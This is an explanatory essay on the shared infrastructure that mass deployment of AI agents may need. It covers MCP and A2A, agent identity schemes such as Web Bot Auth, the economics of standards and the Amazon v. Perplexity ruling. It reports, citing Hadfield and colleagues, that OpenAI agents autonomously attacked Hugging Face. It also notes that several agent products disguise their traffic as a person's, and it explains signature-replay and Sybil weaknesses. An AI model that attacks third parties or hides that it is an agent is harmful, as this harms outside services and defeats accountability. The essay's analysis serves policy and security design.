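# The shared infrastructure that mass deployment of AI agents may require

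## AI agents and the systems they share

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as buying goods or booking travel, with limited step-by-step direction. A chatbot only answers the person typing to it, while an agent also opens websites, sends requests to other companies' software and spends money. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) contrast agents with ordinary software. A sorting program needs an exact specification, but an agent can start from a loose instruction and fill in the rest. This accounts for much of an agent's usefulness, but it also causes many problems, because the service that receives the agent's request does not have the original instruction and cannot identify which details the agent added.

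If people and companies send large numbers of AI agents to use services run by strangers, the operators of those services will want to know whom each agent acts for, what it is allowed to do and who is responsible for its mistakes. Researchers, companies and engineers have proposed shared systems to supply that information, much as existing systems let a browser connect safely to an online shop it has never visited.

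So far agents have spread furthest in large companies. In McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Use within any single business function is lower. Across all 1,719 respondents, only 12% were scaling agents in IT, the leading function, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 17% to 20% of American businesses use AI of any kind.

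Web traffic from agents is also growing fast from a small base. Fortune (2026), citing the security firm HUMAN Security, reported that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, a summary of the same firm's data, puts such traffic at a tiny percentage of the total in 2025, so mass deployment is still partly a forecast.

### A cheap flight, booked badly

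*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. The traveller receives a business-class ticket that they cannot cancel.

The traveller is the principal, meaning the person or organisation for whom an agent acts. The agent provider is the company that builds or runs the traveller's agent and offers it to the public. The booking agency is a relying party, meaning a service or another agent that must decide whether to accept an agent's request. These roles change along the chain of requests. When the agency's agent sends a request to the airline, the airline becomes the relying party, and the agency's agent is acting for the agency and, in a looser sense, for the traveller too.

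Any of the three agents could be at fault. Perhaps the traveller's agent passed on the dates but left out the word "cheap". Perhaps the agency's agent chose the fare with the higher commission. Or perhaps the airline's agent had no economy seats left and offered the next available seat, and neither of the other agents objected. Each company can blame another, and the traveller can't tell which one to ask for a refund. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that every party keep linked records to show where the fault occurred.

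The three agents need a protocol to exchange anything. A protocol is an agreed format and order for messages between systems, like the ones email and the web use. The traveller's agent may also need a registry to find the agency's agent. A registry is a maintained list that ties names to agents, tools, keys or owners, much as a national company register ties firms to their directors.

A standard is a published specification that many parties agree to follow. It need not concern messages (the dimensions of a shipping container are a standard). Standards bodies develop and publish these specifications, and one of them, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), is responsible for many of the internet's protocols. A document can circulate within the IETF long before it is a standard. For instance, the text by Kühlewind and Birkholz, of Ericsson and Fraunhofer SIT, is an individual draft that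 the IETF has not endorsed.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

Many of the proposals for agents rely on a few pieces of cryptography that are decades old and in daily use on the web.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files that share a string. For example, if the booking agency stores the hash of the request "cheap flight" when it arrives, a later change to "comfortable flight" will show up as a mismatch.

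Anyone can compute a hash, so a hash alone does not reveal who wrote the message. A public-key signature does that job. The signer holds a pair of linked numbers: a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. The signer combines the private key with the hash of a message to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the matching private key signed exactly that message. If the airline signs the offer "business class, no cancellation", for example, it will find it hard to maintain afterwards that it offered an economy seat. (It could still plead that somebody stole the key.)

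All of this assumes that the public key belongs to the airline. A certificate is a statement, signed by a party that others already trust, that a particular public key belongs to a particular name. When a browser opens an airline's website, for example, the site presents a certificate tying its key to the airline's domain name, and the browser checks the certificate before showing the page.

Credential is the broader term for any signed statement about an agent or principal that a relying party can check, such as a statement that an agent may spend up to 200 euros. None of these tools ensures that the people using them are honest, so an airline with a valid certificate can still sign a bad offer.

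### What agent infrastructure is for

Chan and colleagues gave shared systems of this kind the general name "agent infrastructure", which they define as "technical systems and shared protocols external to agents" that are meant to mediate and influence how agents interact with and affect their surroundings. The definition excludes an agent's memory and the cloud computers it runs on, because they only keep the agent working. It includes a login system that ties an agent to its user, even if that system is an old one with a small extension.

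Chan and colleagues give this infrastructure three functions. The first is attribution, which connects actions, properties and other information to particular agents, users or other actors. They compare it to a number plate, which can be traced to a person through a register without displaying anyone's name. Similarly, an intermediary could hold the link between an agent and its principal and reveal it only when, say, a legal claim requires it. Attribution also covers checkable claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use or how much freedom its user has given it. In the flight case, it would establish which agents took part and the legal person behind each.

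Other infrastructure shapes interactions as they happen. A website could give agents a separate entrance from people and close it for an hour if malicious text began to spread from agent to agent. An oversight layer, which combines monitoring with a way for somebody to intervene, could hold an unusual purchase until the traveller approves it. This kind of infrastructure also includes the messaging protocols agents use to communicate with each other.

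The remaining function is detecting and remedying harm. It includes incident reporting channels and rollbacks, which void or undo an agent's actions. For example, a rollback would cancel the business-class ticket and refund the money.

Chan and colleagues call their catalogue incomplete and take no position on what to build first. The items differ in how much they depend on adoption by others. An oversight layer helps even the first company to install one, but an agent's identity number helps only if the parties the agent deals with recognise it.

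Chan and colleagues argue that better training of the agents themselves would not make this infrastructure unnecessary, just as a city with driving lessons still needs traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras. The analogy is fair, but it does not explain why training is not enough. When the airline's agent receives a message from another agent, it cannot see how the sender was trained, and a user may have modified the sender since. Even knowing the underlying model would help little, because many copies of one model run at the same time with different users, instructions and tools.

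The airline may most want to know who will answer for the agent's actions. The summary of *Infrastructure for AI Agents* from the Centre for the Governance of AI says that alignment techniques, the methods developers use to make a model behave as they intend, cannot assure other parties that a human will be held responsible when a user orders an agent to do something illegal. Training might make the agent refuse the order, but the airline would still not know who gave it or where to send a claim. One provider's training also does not change anyone else's systems. The airline's booking software must accept a reversal before a ticket can be undone, however well the traveller's agent behaves.

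Training can replace shared infrastructure most easily in communication, though only partly. In 2025, Chan and colleagues noted that agents had difficulty with web pages made for people but might soon overcome it. An agent that can use any booking page has less need of a special format for communicating with airlines. Training can hardly replace an accountable person, however. Infrastructure cannot replace training either, since a fully traceable agent can still buy the wrong ticket.

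### MCP and A2A

Two protocols for agents' messages are already in wide use. One, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), connects an agent to tools. Its developers compare it to a USB-C port, which lets many devices use the same plug. Without tools, according to Granados's *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (2026), the model suggests a list of steps and the user carries them out one by one, opening the calendar, finding the document and sending the email. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 to let software take those steps. About a year later, it donated the protocol to an industry consortium, the Agentic AI Foundation (SiliconANGLE, *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements*, 2026).

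A company that wants agents to use its system runs an MCP server, which lists tools and describes each one's inputs and outputs. The agent's application fetches the list, the model picks a tool, and the application sends the call and receives the result. An airline might offer one tool that searches fares and another that buys a seat. The protocol version released in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026) also lets a server respond to a call by asking for something more, such as the user's confirmation, before it goes ahead. The airline decides whether its seat-buying tool uses this to ask if the traveller accepts a ticket that can't be cancelled.

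The project counts close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. This figure measures developers' interest and, only loosely, how many agents are in use.

MCP covers one connection at a time. The sample request that the project published with the July version identifies the client by a program's name and version number, which don't show whom the program serves. MCP handles permission through OAuth, a web standard that lets a program use someone's account without having the password. With OAuth, a service can identify which account an agent is using there, but Chan and colleagues point out that OAuth cannot connect an agent's activity across several services or trace a sub-agent back to the agent that created it.

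Agent2Agent, or A2A, which Google published in April 2025, connects one agent to another. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, reduces it to four objects:

- an agent card, which is a file at a fixed address on a company's website that lists what the agent can do, how to reach it and how to log in;
- a task, which is a unit of work with its own identifier and status;
- a message, which carries text or data between the agents;
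- an artifact, which is whatever the task produces.

The traveller's agent would fetch the agency's card and send a message asking for a cheap flight. It would then receive a task identifier, follow the task's status from "submitted" through "working" to "completed", and collect the ticket as the artifact. If the agency's agent needed an answer or permission partway through, it could pause the task and ask.

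A2A assumes that the other agent is opaque, so the traveller's agent can see the card, the task and its status, but not the other agent's tools, memory or plan. This lets strangers and competitors connect without opening their systems to each other, and more than 150 organisations support the protocol. However, the traveller's agent also cannot see the agency's dealings with the airline, where the word "cheap" may have been left out of the request.

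The two protocols are complementary. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) describes a restaurant manager's agent that reads the stock list through MCP and orders a missing ingredient from a supplier's agent through A2A. Two further protocols handle checkout and proof that somebody authorised the purchase. A2A deliberately has no single global registry, so that organisations can use a public catalogue, an internal one or a plain list of addresses. Ghumare counts a registry among the things the protocol is missing, along with payment and fixed meanings for the skills that a card advertises, so the agency's agent has to decide for itself what "books cheap flights" means.

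Cards can carry signatures, which guard against an attacker who copies a trusted card and changes only the address that receives requests. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card since the key's holder signed it. A2A still leaves the client to decide whether to deal with that holder.

*The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) lists half a dozen other protocols, three of which share the initials ACP, and quotes the Forrester analyst David Mooter calling the situation a "land grab".

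*What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (Schifter, 2026) describes how these gaps affected an assistant at Eon, a cloud data company. The assistant passes staff questions to specialist agents. The right answer depended on who was asking, because teams define terms such as "active customer" differently, but A2A had no standard place to put the asker's identity. Answers also came without the information needed to check them. For example, a statement that tasks had succeeded 41,203 times last week did not include the tables behind it, their age or the definition of success. Eon wrote its own extension to carry the missing background and put the user's identity in the label that marks a conversation. Schifter would choose A2A again, but warns that this way of passing identity works because Eon owns both ends of the connection. The traveller's agent, the booking agency and the airline have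 no common owner who could set this up.

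## Does mass deployment force shared infrastructure?

Chan and colleagues expect agent infrastructure to become as indispensable to agents as HTTPS, the protocol that secures web pages, is to the internet. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), drawing on a workshop of researchers, AI companies and regulators, likewise call for new laws, protocols and institutions that would make agents accountable. Both rely on roughly the same argument, which has four premises:

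1. Agents will deal with many strangers, meaning services and other agents whose operators have no earlier relationship with the agent's principal or provider.
2. Private arrangements between pairs of companies become too expensive as the number of companies grows.
3. Existing systems assume that the other party is a human or a known program.
4. The losses from this gap will exceed the cost of agreeing on something shared.

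Even if all four are true, shared systems won't necessarily be built, because the companies best placed to build them may not be the ones losing money.

The evidence that agents will meet many strangers is mostly indirect. Hadfield and colleagues cite a July 2026 report from Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. It found that more than half of internet traffic was non-human and that requests from AI agents had grown by over 1,700%. But non-human traffic includes search-engine crawlers and other simple bots, and agent traffic started from a small base. Hadfield and colleagues also cite a 2025 survey by the consultancy BCG, in which 42% of consumers said they would let AI do all their shopping in at least one product category, though they may not actually do so. Many agents today also work inside a single company, as Eon's do. Agents seem most likely to meet strangers in shopping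 and travel, where people already buy from companies they have never used before.

### The integration arithmetic

Suppose 200 agent providers each want to connect their agents to the same 10,000 services. If every provider builds a separate link to every service, they need 200 × 10,000 = 2,000,000 links. If everyone follows one protocol, each provider and each service implements it once, for a total of 200 + 10,000 = 10,200 implementations. Doubling the number of providers and services quadruples the links but only doubles the implementations. If each link or implementation takes $5,000 of engineering time, the links would cost $10 billion and the implementations $51 million.

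This usual argument for a standard is weaker than it looks, because most pairs of companies have no reason to connect. If the average provider needs only 51 services, separate links also number 10,200, so a standard would not reduce the total. An agent that only books flights might never need that many services.

The arithmetic also supports a private hub as much as an open protocol. If all 10,200 companies connect to one intermediary, they need 10,200 connections. With three rival hubs, each connected to every company, they need only 30,600. This is a good argument against building every link separately, but it doesn't show that the alternative must be public or that there must be only one.

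This count covers formats but leaves out trust. Even when the traveller's agent and the airline share a format, the airline still has to decide whether to sell that agent a ticket. Trust has to be checked for two million pairs as well, and a common format doesn't reduce that work.

### One platform for everything

The owner of a hub can also identify the agents that use it and trace their mistakes. SpruceID's *Who Sent This Agent?* explains that an agent is easiest to identify when it stays inside one provider's systems. The provider knows which account created the agent, can connect that account to a verified person and can watch what the agent does. If one company ran the traveller's, the agency's and the airline's agents, it could read all three logs, find where the word "cheap" disappeared and refund the ticket. This arrangement would not need a public registry or credentials that strangers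 can check.

SpruceID, which sells identity systems to governments and so has an interest in the answer, objects that a closed platform would accumulate a detailed record of how people use agents. Users would depend on the company that holds both the system and the history, and governments might want the records too. These objections concern the consequences of a closed platform and don't show that it wouldn't work.

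A more practical difficulty is that an agent may combine parts from several companies. It might use one company's model for reasoning, a second company's model for a specialised task and a third company's browser. Each company sees only the requests it receives, so none can vouch for the whole chain of requests. SpruceID notes that someone tracing the agent's actions may then find only an API key, which is a password for software, rather than a person.

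Several closed platforms could still manage without open infrastructure by making agreements with each other. Five platforms, for example, would need only ten agreements to connect every pair. This makes closed platforms a real alternative if a few companies come to dominate, but they would be a poor one if agents are still built from many suppliers' parts.

### Translating formats and agreeing new ones

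Marro and Torr (2025), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, focus on the cost of building each connection between services rather than the number of connections. A language model can read two companies' documentation, work out that "departure" in one system means "outbound date" in the other, and write code to convert between them. They argue that this makes connections cheap and "effectively unavoidable", even where a company would prefer to stay closed. They also predict an inevitable outcome, but it is connection between services, with or without a common standard.

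A gateway, which is a service that translates between protocols, applies the same idea once for many users. Eight competing protocols need only 28 two-way translators to cover every pair. But a gateway cannot supply information that the original message lacks, and if one protocol carries the principal's identity and another has no place for it, the identity is lost in translation. Once the gateway rewrites a message, the airline also can no longer check the traveller's signature against it. The gateway must either pass along the original or require the airline to trust the gateway's version.

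Agents might also agree on formats as they go. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) describes Agora, a system built for this. Two agents begin in ordinary language. If they keep exchanging the same kind of request, they negotiate a format, record it in a plain-text document, and each write code that handles it without calling the language model. The document is identified by its hash, so no central authority has to assign identifiers.

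In their first demonstration, an agent for a London tour company asked a weather agent for forecasts. The agents settled on a request with two fields, place and date, and a reply with three. Negotiating the format and writing the code cost $0.043, while an exchange in ordinary language cost $0.020 on average, so the format paid for itself if the agents used it more than twice. The second demonstration had 100 agents and 1,000 requests, such as food orders and hotel bookings. It cost $7.67 with Agora and $36.23 in ordinary language alone.

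At $0.043 each, all two million links in the earlier example would cost $86,000. That is far below the $51 million for implementing a shared protocol by hand, and it would remove the main economic argument for a common format. Harder cases would probably cost more per link, though. A flight booking involves fare conditions, refunds and passenger data, and a mistake does more harm than a wrong forecast. Marro and Torr themselves warn that agents can omit fields or invent matches between them, which silently corrupts data, and that a small change to a service can break the code.

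Agora also used a lot of shared infrastructure. Its messages travelled over HTTPS in JSON, a common data format. The researchers gave the agents each other's addresses and set up the links between them by hand, and the agents stored their formats in three shared databases. The *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (2025), which proposes a similar kind of negotiation, concedes that negotiating for every exchange would be enormously expensive. Agents could save the results and share them, but the paper leaves open what would motivate anyone to upload them.

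Agreeing on a format is also easier than agreeing on what the words mean. Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, tested a protocol layer that clarifies ambiguous requests against a shared schema, which is a fixed description of the possible fields and meanings. Accuracy rose by 13 to 72 percentage points over blind guessing. For open-ended questions the schema itself produced the gain, but for filling in a fixed set of details, the back-and-forth between the agents was enough. This suggests that an agent can get a date and a destination right by asking, and that shared definitions matter more when a request has no fixed form. (Blind guessing is a low bar, however.)

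None of these methods helps the airline find out who is behind the agent. Two agents can negotiate a format that works well and then use it for a fraudulent purchase. Marro and Torr recognise this, and their proposals include agent IDs and signed documents that state what an agent may do.

### Existing accounts and human websites

Existing systems identify principals better than advocates of new infrastructure tend to suggest. If an agent buys a ticket through the traveller's account, the airline knows which customer to charge. Banks must check who their customers are, so a payment can usually be traced to a person. Chan and colleagues see gaps where an account is tied only to a pseudonym, and where agents deal directly with other agents without a comparable login.

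Agents can increasingly avoid those gaps by using the same websites as people. Marro and Torr report that the best score on WebArena, a test of tasks on websites, rose from 8.87% in March 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, compared with 78.24% for humans. An agent that can use the airline's own booking page doesn't need the agency's agent. The airline would make one sale, to one identified customer, on a page that shows whether the ticket is refundable.

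A court case has tested whether websites can stop this. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that shops on Amazon from the user's own account. Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026) describes how the assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the page. Amazon obtained an order against the assistant in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court threw it out on 4 August. The judges held that, under federal and Californian anti-hacking law, the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left the ruling in place in September.

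The law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) points out that the ruling concerned a preliminary order and left open contract claims, including breach of a website's terms of service. A court might also rule differently on an agent with more autonomy, or on one whose maker's servers contact the website directly.

Amazon also alleged that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent, although the retailer could see whose account was in use. Such identification hardly matters for payment and delivery, but it matters more to a site that wants to apply separate rules to agents. Without it, a site may try to block them all. Marro and Torr mention a Cloudflare tool that leads suspected AI crawlers through decoy pages of nonsense. Such defences could trap useful agents along with abusive ones, so providers have a reason to want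 an accepted way to declare an agent. Still, the judges found Amazon's evidence of irreparable harm weak.

### Who pays and who loses

The claim that losses will exceed the cost of agreement has the least evidence. Hadfield and colleagues give one example, not an estimate of total losses. OpenAI agents autonomously attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack was eventually traceable to OpenAI, although no general ID system for agents exists. They argue that a careful attacker could leave no trail, leaving victims with no recourse. This is right, but a careful attacker would not register for an ID either. IDs would help mainly if the services an attacker needs, such as companies that rent out computers, refused unregistered agents.

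If the losses are nevertheless large, companies may or may not agree on a common system, for reasons economists have long studied. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) defines a direct network effect as one in which each user gains more from a product, and has more reason to adopt it, as others adopt it. Telephones are the classic example. An indirect network effect works through a related market. For example, a computer with more users attracts more software. MCP has an indirect network effect because, as more agents use it, more companies find it worthwhile to run MCP servers, and those servers attract more agents.

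Network effects can make a market "tip", which means that a system that looks likely to win attracts users for that reason and then does win. They can therefore produce a common protocol without any agreement or compulsion. They can also leave users split between systems, since people who would all gain from a common choice may fail to coordinate. Klemperer adds that early adopters have too much influence over the result. Later users inherit the choice and are locked in, because moving alone to a better system would cut them off from everyone else. Chan and colleagues fear the same for agents, and cite the protocol that routes internet traffic, where a secure version has spread slowly despite serious failures. (Some economists, notably Liebowitz and Margolis, doubt that network effects are significant in general. Klemperer considers this probably a minority view.)

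Large companies may not want a common system. Compatibility lets customers of a small company enjoy the whole network, which removes the large company's advantage. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) concludes that firms probably seek incompatibility too often. For instance, a dominant agent provider could run an ID system that doesn't accept its competitors' IDs. This would be more profitable for the provider than a common system, but less useful to everyone else.

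A public good, such as a lighthouse, is something that people can use without paying for it and that one person's use does not diminish. Because a ship's owner can use the lighthouse without contributing, he has a reason to let others pay for it. A network effect gives people a reason to join instead, since somebody who stays off a telephone network gets none of its benefits.

Firms will therefore pay for functions that help them directly, such as connecting agents to tools or holding unusual purchases for approval. But Chan and colleagues doubt that the market will supply enough of even these functions, since an agent provider may be reluctant to offer controls that reduce its income from transactions or advertising.

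Other functions mainly benefit outsiders rather than the company that provides them. A company that reports an incident warns all the others but damages its own reputation. A merchant that lets agents reverse purchases helps its customers but finds it harder to predict demand. A provider that makes its agents traceable mainly helps people who might otherwise have nobody to sue, but it pays for the system and may then face their claims. Companies might therefore not build a shared system for these functions, even if the total losses could far exceed its cost.

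### A test for "forced"

Mass deployment forces a shared system if dealings between strangers break down without it, no private substitute fixes the problem, and those who bear the loss can make the others adopt it. Private substitutes include closed platforms, gateways, existing accounts and formats that agents negotiate themselves. The power to compel adoption can come from the law or from control over something the other side needs.

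A common message format does not pass this test, because without one the traveller's agent can still use the airline's website or translate its request, though less reliably. Companies may well adopt a common format anyway because it saves them money.

The need to trace agents that attack strangers fails to force shared infrastructure for a different reason. The harm is real and the victim may be unable to get a platform's private records, but the victim never agreed to deal with the agent and so can't apply pressure by refusing to do business with it. Legislators, or companies that the attacker depends on, would have to require the infrastructure. An airline that must refund unauthorised bookings has more power, because it can refuse to sell to any agent without proof of its authority. If the airline's own login cannot supply that proof, and enough airlines refuse such agents, agent providers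 will have to adopt a system that the airlines accept.

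## Agent identity

An airline that refuses to deal with unidentified agents first has to decide what it wants identified. When an agent asks for a ticket, "identity" can mean at least five things:

- the model, which is the trained AI system that chooses the agent's next step, such as Claude Sonnet 4;
- the software product built around one or more models, such as ChatGPT Agent;
- the running instance, which is one copy of the product working on one task;
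- the agent provider, such as OpenAI;
- the principal, such as the traveller.

The model is usually the least useful of these to the airline. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined 30 prominent agents and found that almost all rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. An airline that blocked one family because of a single bad agent would also block many unrelated products.

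### Which identity a service needs

To block abuse, a site needs a name that the abuser can't easily replace. An instance's name doesn't work, because whoever runs the instance can start another in seconds. The provider's name usually works better, since a provider has a reputation to lose and can close the abuser's account. But if the provider does nothing and the site blocks the provider, its honest users lose access too.

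Before giving an agent access, the airline needs evidence that the traveller authorised the request. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, points out that a service that knows only which software sent a request has very little basis for deciding whether to allow it. A service can also check an agent's authority without learning who granted it. The airline may need to identify the particular copy of the agent, so that it can cut off one hijacked copy and keep serving the rest. What an identified agent may do is a separate question, about delegated authority.

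To assign liability, the airline needs the name of a person or company that a court can order to pay. The agent itself doesn't qualify. McCarthy (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the appeals judges in the dispute over Perplexity's shopping assistant held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person" under the anti-hacking law. That leaves the principal and the provider, and the airline can't know in advance which of them a court would hold responsible. In a comment on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman suggests that a provider could become the legally relevant actor if it does enough to help its users, though nobody yet knows how much help is enough. A cautious airline would therefore want a way to reach both the principal and the provider.

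Sometimes two companies share the role of provider. Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's Breeze, a platform on which businesses set up their own agents. HubSpot can't foresee every use, and the business can't inspect the underlying model, so either company might be the right one to handle a complaint about a Breeze agent.

### Web Bot Auth, step by step

Websites have long recognised automated visitors by their User-Agent string, a line of text with which a browser or other program identifies itself, but any other program can copy it. Providers also publish lists of the network addresses their software uses, but many rent those addresses from cloud companies, which makes it hard to tell who is sending the traffic. A password would be harder to fake, but the provider would have to arrange one with every site.

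Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose public-key signatures instead. Their protocol, usually called Web Bot Auth, needs no earlier relationship between the provider and the site. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google. Their text is an IETF working group's draft, which puts it further along than an individual draft, but it isn't a standard yet. It works as follows:

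1. The provider creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one in a file at a fixed address on its website.
2. When the agent requests a page, it adds three headers, which are lines of information that travel with a web request. One gives the provider's web address. Another lists what the signature covers, when it expires and which key the agent used. The last contains the signature.
3. The site fetches the provider's key file, unless it has a recent copy, and finds the key that the request names.
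4. The site checks the signature against the request and makes sure it hasn't expired.
5. If everything matches, the site treats the address of the key file as the agent's identity. It can then admit the agent, slow it down or block it, and can recognise it next time.

Because the identity is an address rather than a key, a provider can replace its keys without losing its reputation. But the site must store each key together with the address it came from. Otherwise an attacker could publish a key at its own address, wait for the site to save it, and then sign with that key while giving OpenAI's address. OpenAI couldn't notice, because the site would never fetch OpenAI's file.

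A valid signature proves only that someone with a key published at that address signed the covered part of the request. That part can be as little as the name of the site receiving the request and the header with the provider's address. Anyone who sees a request signed this way, such as the operator of a server that relays it, can reuse the signature on the same site until it expires. A signature made for a fare search could therefore accompany a ticket purchase. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours. A provider can also sign the page address, the type of request and a hash of the request's contents, but the draft does not require this.

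The signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether it is harmless or whether the traveller authorised it. An agent that books flights with stolen card numbers could pass the check. The protocol also has no way to revoke a key. If a thief steals one, the provider can delete it from the file, but sites will keep accepting the key until their saved copies of the file expire. The draft's sample file lets sites keep a copy for a day.

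Meunier and Major intend the protocol for honest agents that want sites to recognise them, and warn that a missing signature is not evidence of bad intent. An agent with a poor reputation can move to a new address.

*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) would add more headers, with separate fields for the agent system, the user it represents and the purpose of the visit. In its sample request, the agent field names a model, the user is anonymous and the purpose is personal use. The paper recommends signing these headers to prevent impersonation. A signature would show who stated the purpose, but the stated purpose could still be false.

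### Alternatives to a published key

Other schemes name different things and rely on different parties to vouch for them:

| Scheme | What it usually names | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | A provider's web address | Whoever controls that address |
| Workload identity (SPIFFE, WIMSE) | A program's role in an organisation | That organisation |
| Decentralised identifiers with credentials | Whoever holds a private key | The issuer of each credential |
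| Hardware keys | A chip in one machine | The chip's manufacturer |

SPIFFE is an open standard that lets running programs, called workloads, prove their identity to each other without stored passwords. A helper on each machine checks which program is running, and the organisation's identity server issues that program a certificate, which often lasts only about an hour. The certificate contains a name, such as "booking/fare-search" for the program that looks up an airline's fares. WIMSE, an IETF working group, is extending this approach to requests that pass through several systems. In its designs, a program presents a token tied to its own key and signs each request, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

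This suits a company's own agents, because its administrators know what they are running. But the traveller's agent provider and the airline have no common administrator, so they would first have to exchange and accept each other's root keys, the keys that sign all the other certificates. With 200 providers and 10,000 services, this would again require the two million trust decisions described earlier.

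Decentralised identifiers are meant to avoid a common administrator, so the holder of a key can create one without applying to a central registry. The identifier leads to a document, which may be on a website or a blockchain, that lists the holder's public keys. Separate verifiable credentials contain facts about the holder. For example, a company that has checked a traveller's passport could sign a statement that an agent acts for that traveller. The agent then shows the airline this credential and signs a new message to prove that it holds the private key matching a public key in the document.

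One framework built this way is KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System), which the identity verification company Vouched donated to an industry group in March 2026. According to the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026), agents in early demonstrations completed purchases while the seller verified the agent, the human buyer and the buyer's permission. The foundation also promises verification across organisations without prior coordination. The airline can check the signature without such coordination, but it still has to decide whether it trusts the company that issued the credential.

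KYA-OS has three levels of conformance. The lowest accepts login tokens that companies already use, so a service can conform without using decentralised identifiers. The foundation lists revocation only at the second level and above, and unalterable audit records only at the third. An airline told that an agent "supports KYA-OS" would need to ask which level the agent meets.

Hardware-anchored identity puts the private key in a chip that signs messages but never releases the key. Some chips also produce attestations, which are signed evidence about the software or hardware that produced a message. An airline that receives a booking request from an agent could then check which program the machine was running. But the chip may not identify a particular agent, because thousands of agents may share one server, and a cloud company may move an agent to another server halfway through a booking.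 The chip also can't show whom the agent serves.

### Copies, short lives and false crowds

If a provider runs a thousand copies of one agent under Web Bot Auth, the copies would normally share an address. If a site allows each address 600 requests a minute, the copies average less than one request a minute each. The site also has no standard way to tell which copy is misbehaving. SPIFFE has a similar weakness when copies share a role name. Decentralised identifiers solve this better because each copy can have its own identifier and a credential from the provider.

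Unauthorised copies are harder to deal with because a thief who copies an agent together with its private key can produce signatures that sites cannot distinguish from the original's. Storing the key in a hardware chip prevents the thief from copying it, but malicious software on the same machine may still be able to use the chip to sign.

An agent may also create a sub-agent for one small step, such as converting a price, and delete it 50 milliseconds later. Registering the sub-agent with an outside service could take longer than that. If the sub-agent had a certificate that lasted an hour, a thief could keep using it long after the sub-agent was deleted. It makes more sense for the parent agent to sign a credential that expires within seconds, which also removes most of the need for revocation. Somebody still has to record which parent created the sub-agent, because the traveller may not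 complain until weeks later. If the airline will hold the parent's provider responsible anyway, it may not need to identify the sub-agent.

Most of the schemes cannot detect when a provider swaps the model under the same product name, because the provider's address and keys stay the same and every signature remains valid. Such swaps are common practice. Staufer and colleagues found that nine of the 30 agents let users choose among models from different companies. An attestation could include a hash of the model, but only if the model runs on hardware set up to measure it. The hash would also change after a harmless correction, and it would not show whether the agent had become less reliable. For a refund, the airline hardly needs to know the model. The model matters more if the airline admits only agents that have passed a safety test, because the test may have used the old model.

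One operator can also use a thousand names, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. The operator could use them to get around a limit of one discounted ticket per customer, or to have its own agents recommend each other. Meunier and Major close one loophole by ignoring the part of a web address after a question mark, so that a single key file can't produce endless identities. But an operator can publish many key files, and creating a decentralised identifier can be free. Identities tied to chips cost more to create, but an attacker can rent machines.

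Signatures alone can't fix this, because each false name has a valid key. The site has to tie names to something scarce, such as a registered company, a deposit or a human being. It could also give newcomers a low limit until they have behaved well for a while, though this would put small, honest providers at some disadvantage.

### How many agents identify themselves

Few of the agents in wide use at the end of 2025 had adopted any of this. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues studied, 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Seven published stable User-Agent strings and network addresses that a site could check, but only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Six explicitly used browser-like strings and home or local network addresses, which made their traffic resemble a person's.

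These figures come from public documents and correspondence with companies. The researchers didn't test how the agents behaved, so some of the 21 may disclose more than their documentation suggests. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The index counts products rather than visits, so it doesn't measure what share of agent traffic is identifiable. Its data end on 31 December 2025.

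Sites can try to recognise agents that don't identify themselves. *Whose Agent Are You* (2026) presents a framework for fingerprinting web agents, or inferring what software is visiting from the traces it leaves. This needs no cooperation from the agent's provider. But the inference can be wrong, and a mistake could lock out a person whose browsing looks unusual, perhaps because they use assistive software.

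### Amazon v. Perplexity

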